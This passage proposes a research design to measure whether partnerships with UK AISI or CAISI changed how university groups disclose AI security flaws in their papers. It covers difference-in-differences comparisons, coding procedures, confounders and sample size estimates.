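In a useful study, researchers would first identify university research groups that started working with UK AISI or CAISI. They would collect each group's AI security papers from the two years before the partnership and the two years after, and match the group with one that worked on similar attacks, published at the same conferences and had no government partner.

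Suppose 20% of papers from both kinds of group described private disclosure at the start. Two years later, the share is 45% among the partners and 38% among the others. The partners' share rose by 25 percentage points, but 18 of those would probably have come anyway, so the partnership accounts for about seven. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two shares would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The researchers could partly check this by seeing whether the shares moved together in earlier years.

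The partners' papers should be split into those with government co-authors and those without, because the four explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Joint papers | Partners' other papers | Groups with no partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes spread good practice | More disclosure and shared test code | Same change, perhaps later | Little change at first; more as they adopt the institutes' tools |
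| Institutes bring secrecy | More omitted than in equally dangerous university work | Possibly more omitted, or safer topics | No change |
| Companies set the terms | More omitted or delayed, but only with special model access | Same, when access is special | Same, when access is special |
| The field was changing anyway | Same trend as everyone else | Same trend | Same trend |

The researchers would record the same items for every paper:

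- whether it names who received a report of the flaw, and on what date;
- the number of days between that report and the first public version, including any preprint;
- which prompts, code, model names and success rates it leaves out, and the reason it gives;
- whether its evaluation code is public and actually runs;
- whether anybody outside the team has checked the main result; and
- how the team got access to the model.

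Two people should code each paper independently, using copies without names, affiliations or acknowledgements, since someone who expects a government paper to be secretive will tend to find omissions in it. The researchers should also register the measures in advance, as Navaie did, so they can't choose the most striking one afterwards.

Finding the joint papers would take care. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) is a starting point because its collection draws on 35 laboratories and includes UK AISI. Yamauchi and Katsurai took their data from the papers' PDFs because databases often miss articles or leave out details. In the study of AI preprints, classifying authors whose employers had been unknown raised the monthly collaboration figures by 0.08 to 0.15, which is large given that most corrected values were between 0.33 and 0.47. Authors with two employers would cause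 a similar problem here, since a database may list only the university.

The subject of the research is the most serious confounder. Institutes look for dangerous problems, so their papers would omit more even if officials never requested deletions. The study would have to rate how dangerous each result was and compare papers with similar ratings. Groups that apply to work with a government may also have been more careful, or more comfortable with secrecy, before they applied.

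New conference rules and the field's growth could also skew the results. *Whose Safety?* counts 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers at the conferences it covers. Most 2025 authors must have been fairly new to the subject, and their publishing habits may differ for reasons unrelated to any institute. Comparing papers from the same conference and year would remove some of this distortion.

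The comparison could also miss the institutes' influence on groups outside the partnerships. If a group with no government partner starts sharing its test code because it has adopted Inspect, the comparison group improves and the partnership appears to have made no difference. The researchers should therefore note which papers use an institute's tools or cite its guidance.

If 22% of papers mention disclosure, as in 2024, and the partnerships raise that share by 15 percentage points, the study would need about 260 papers from each kind of group in each period, or more than 1,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would need more if papers from the same laboratory resemble one another. A first attempt with a few dozen joint papers could detect only a very large change.

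Counting papers would also miss those that were never published. The researchers could start from lists of funded projects, such as UK AISI's 60 alignment projects and 20 systemic safety projects, and ask each team in confidence what happened to its drafts. They should also ask the matched university groups the same question. Academics often abandon papers because a result fails or a student leaves, so without that comparison, abandoned government projects would look suspicious.
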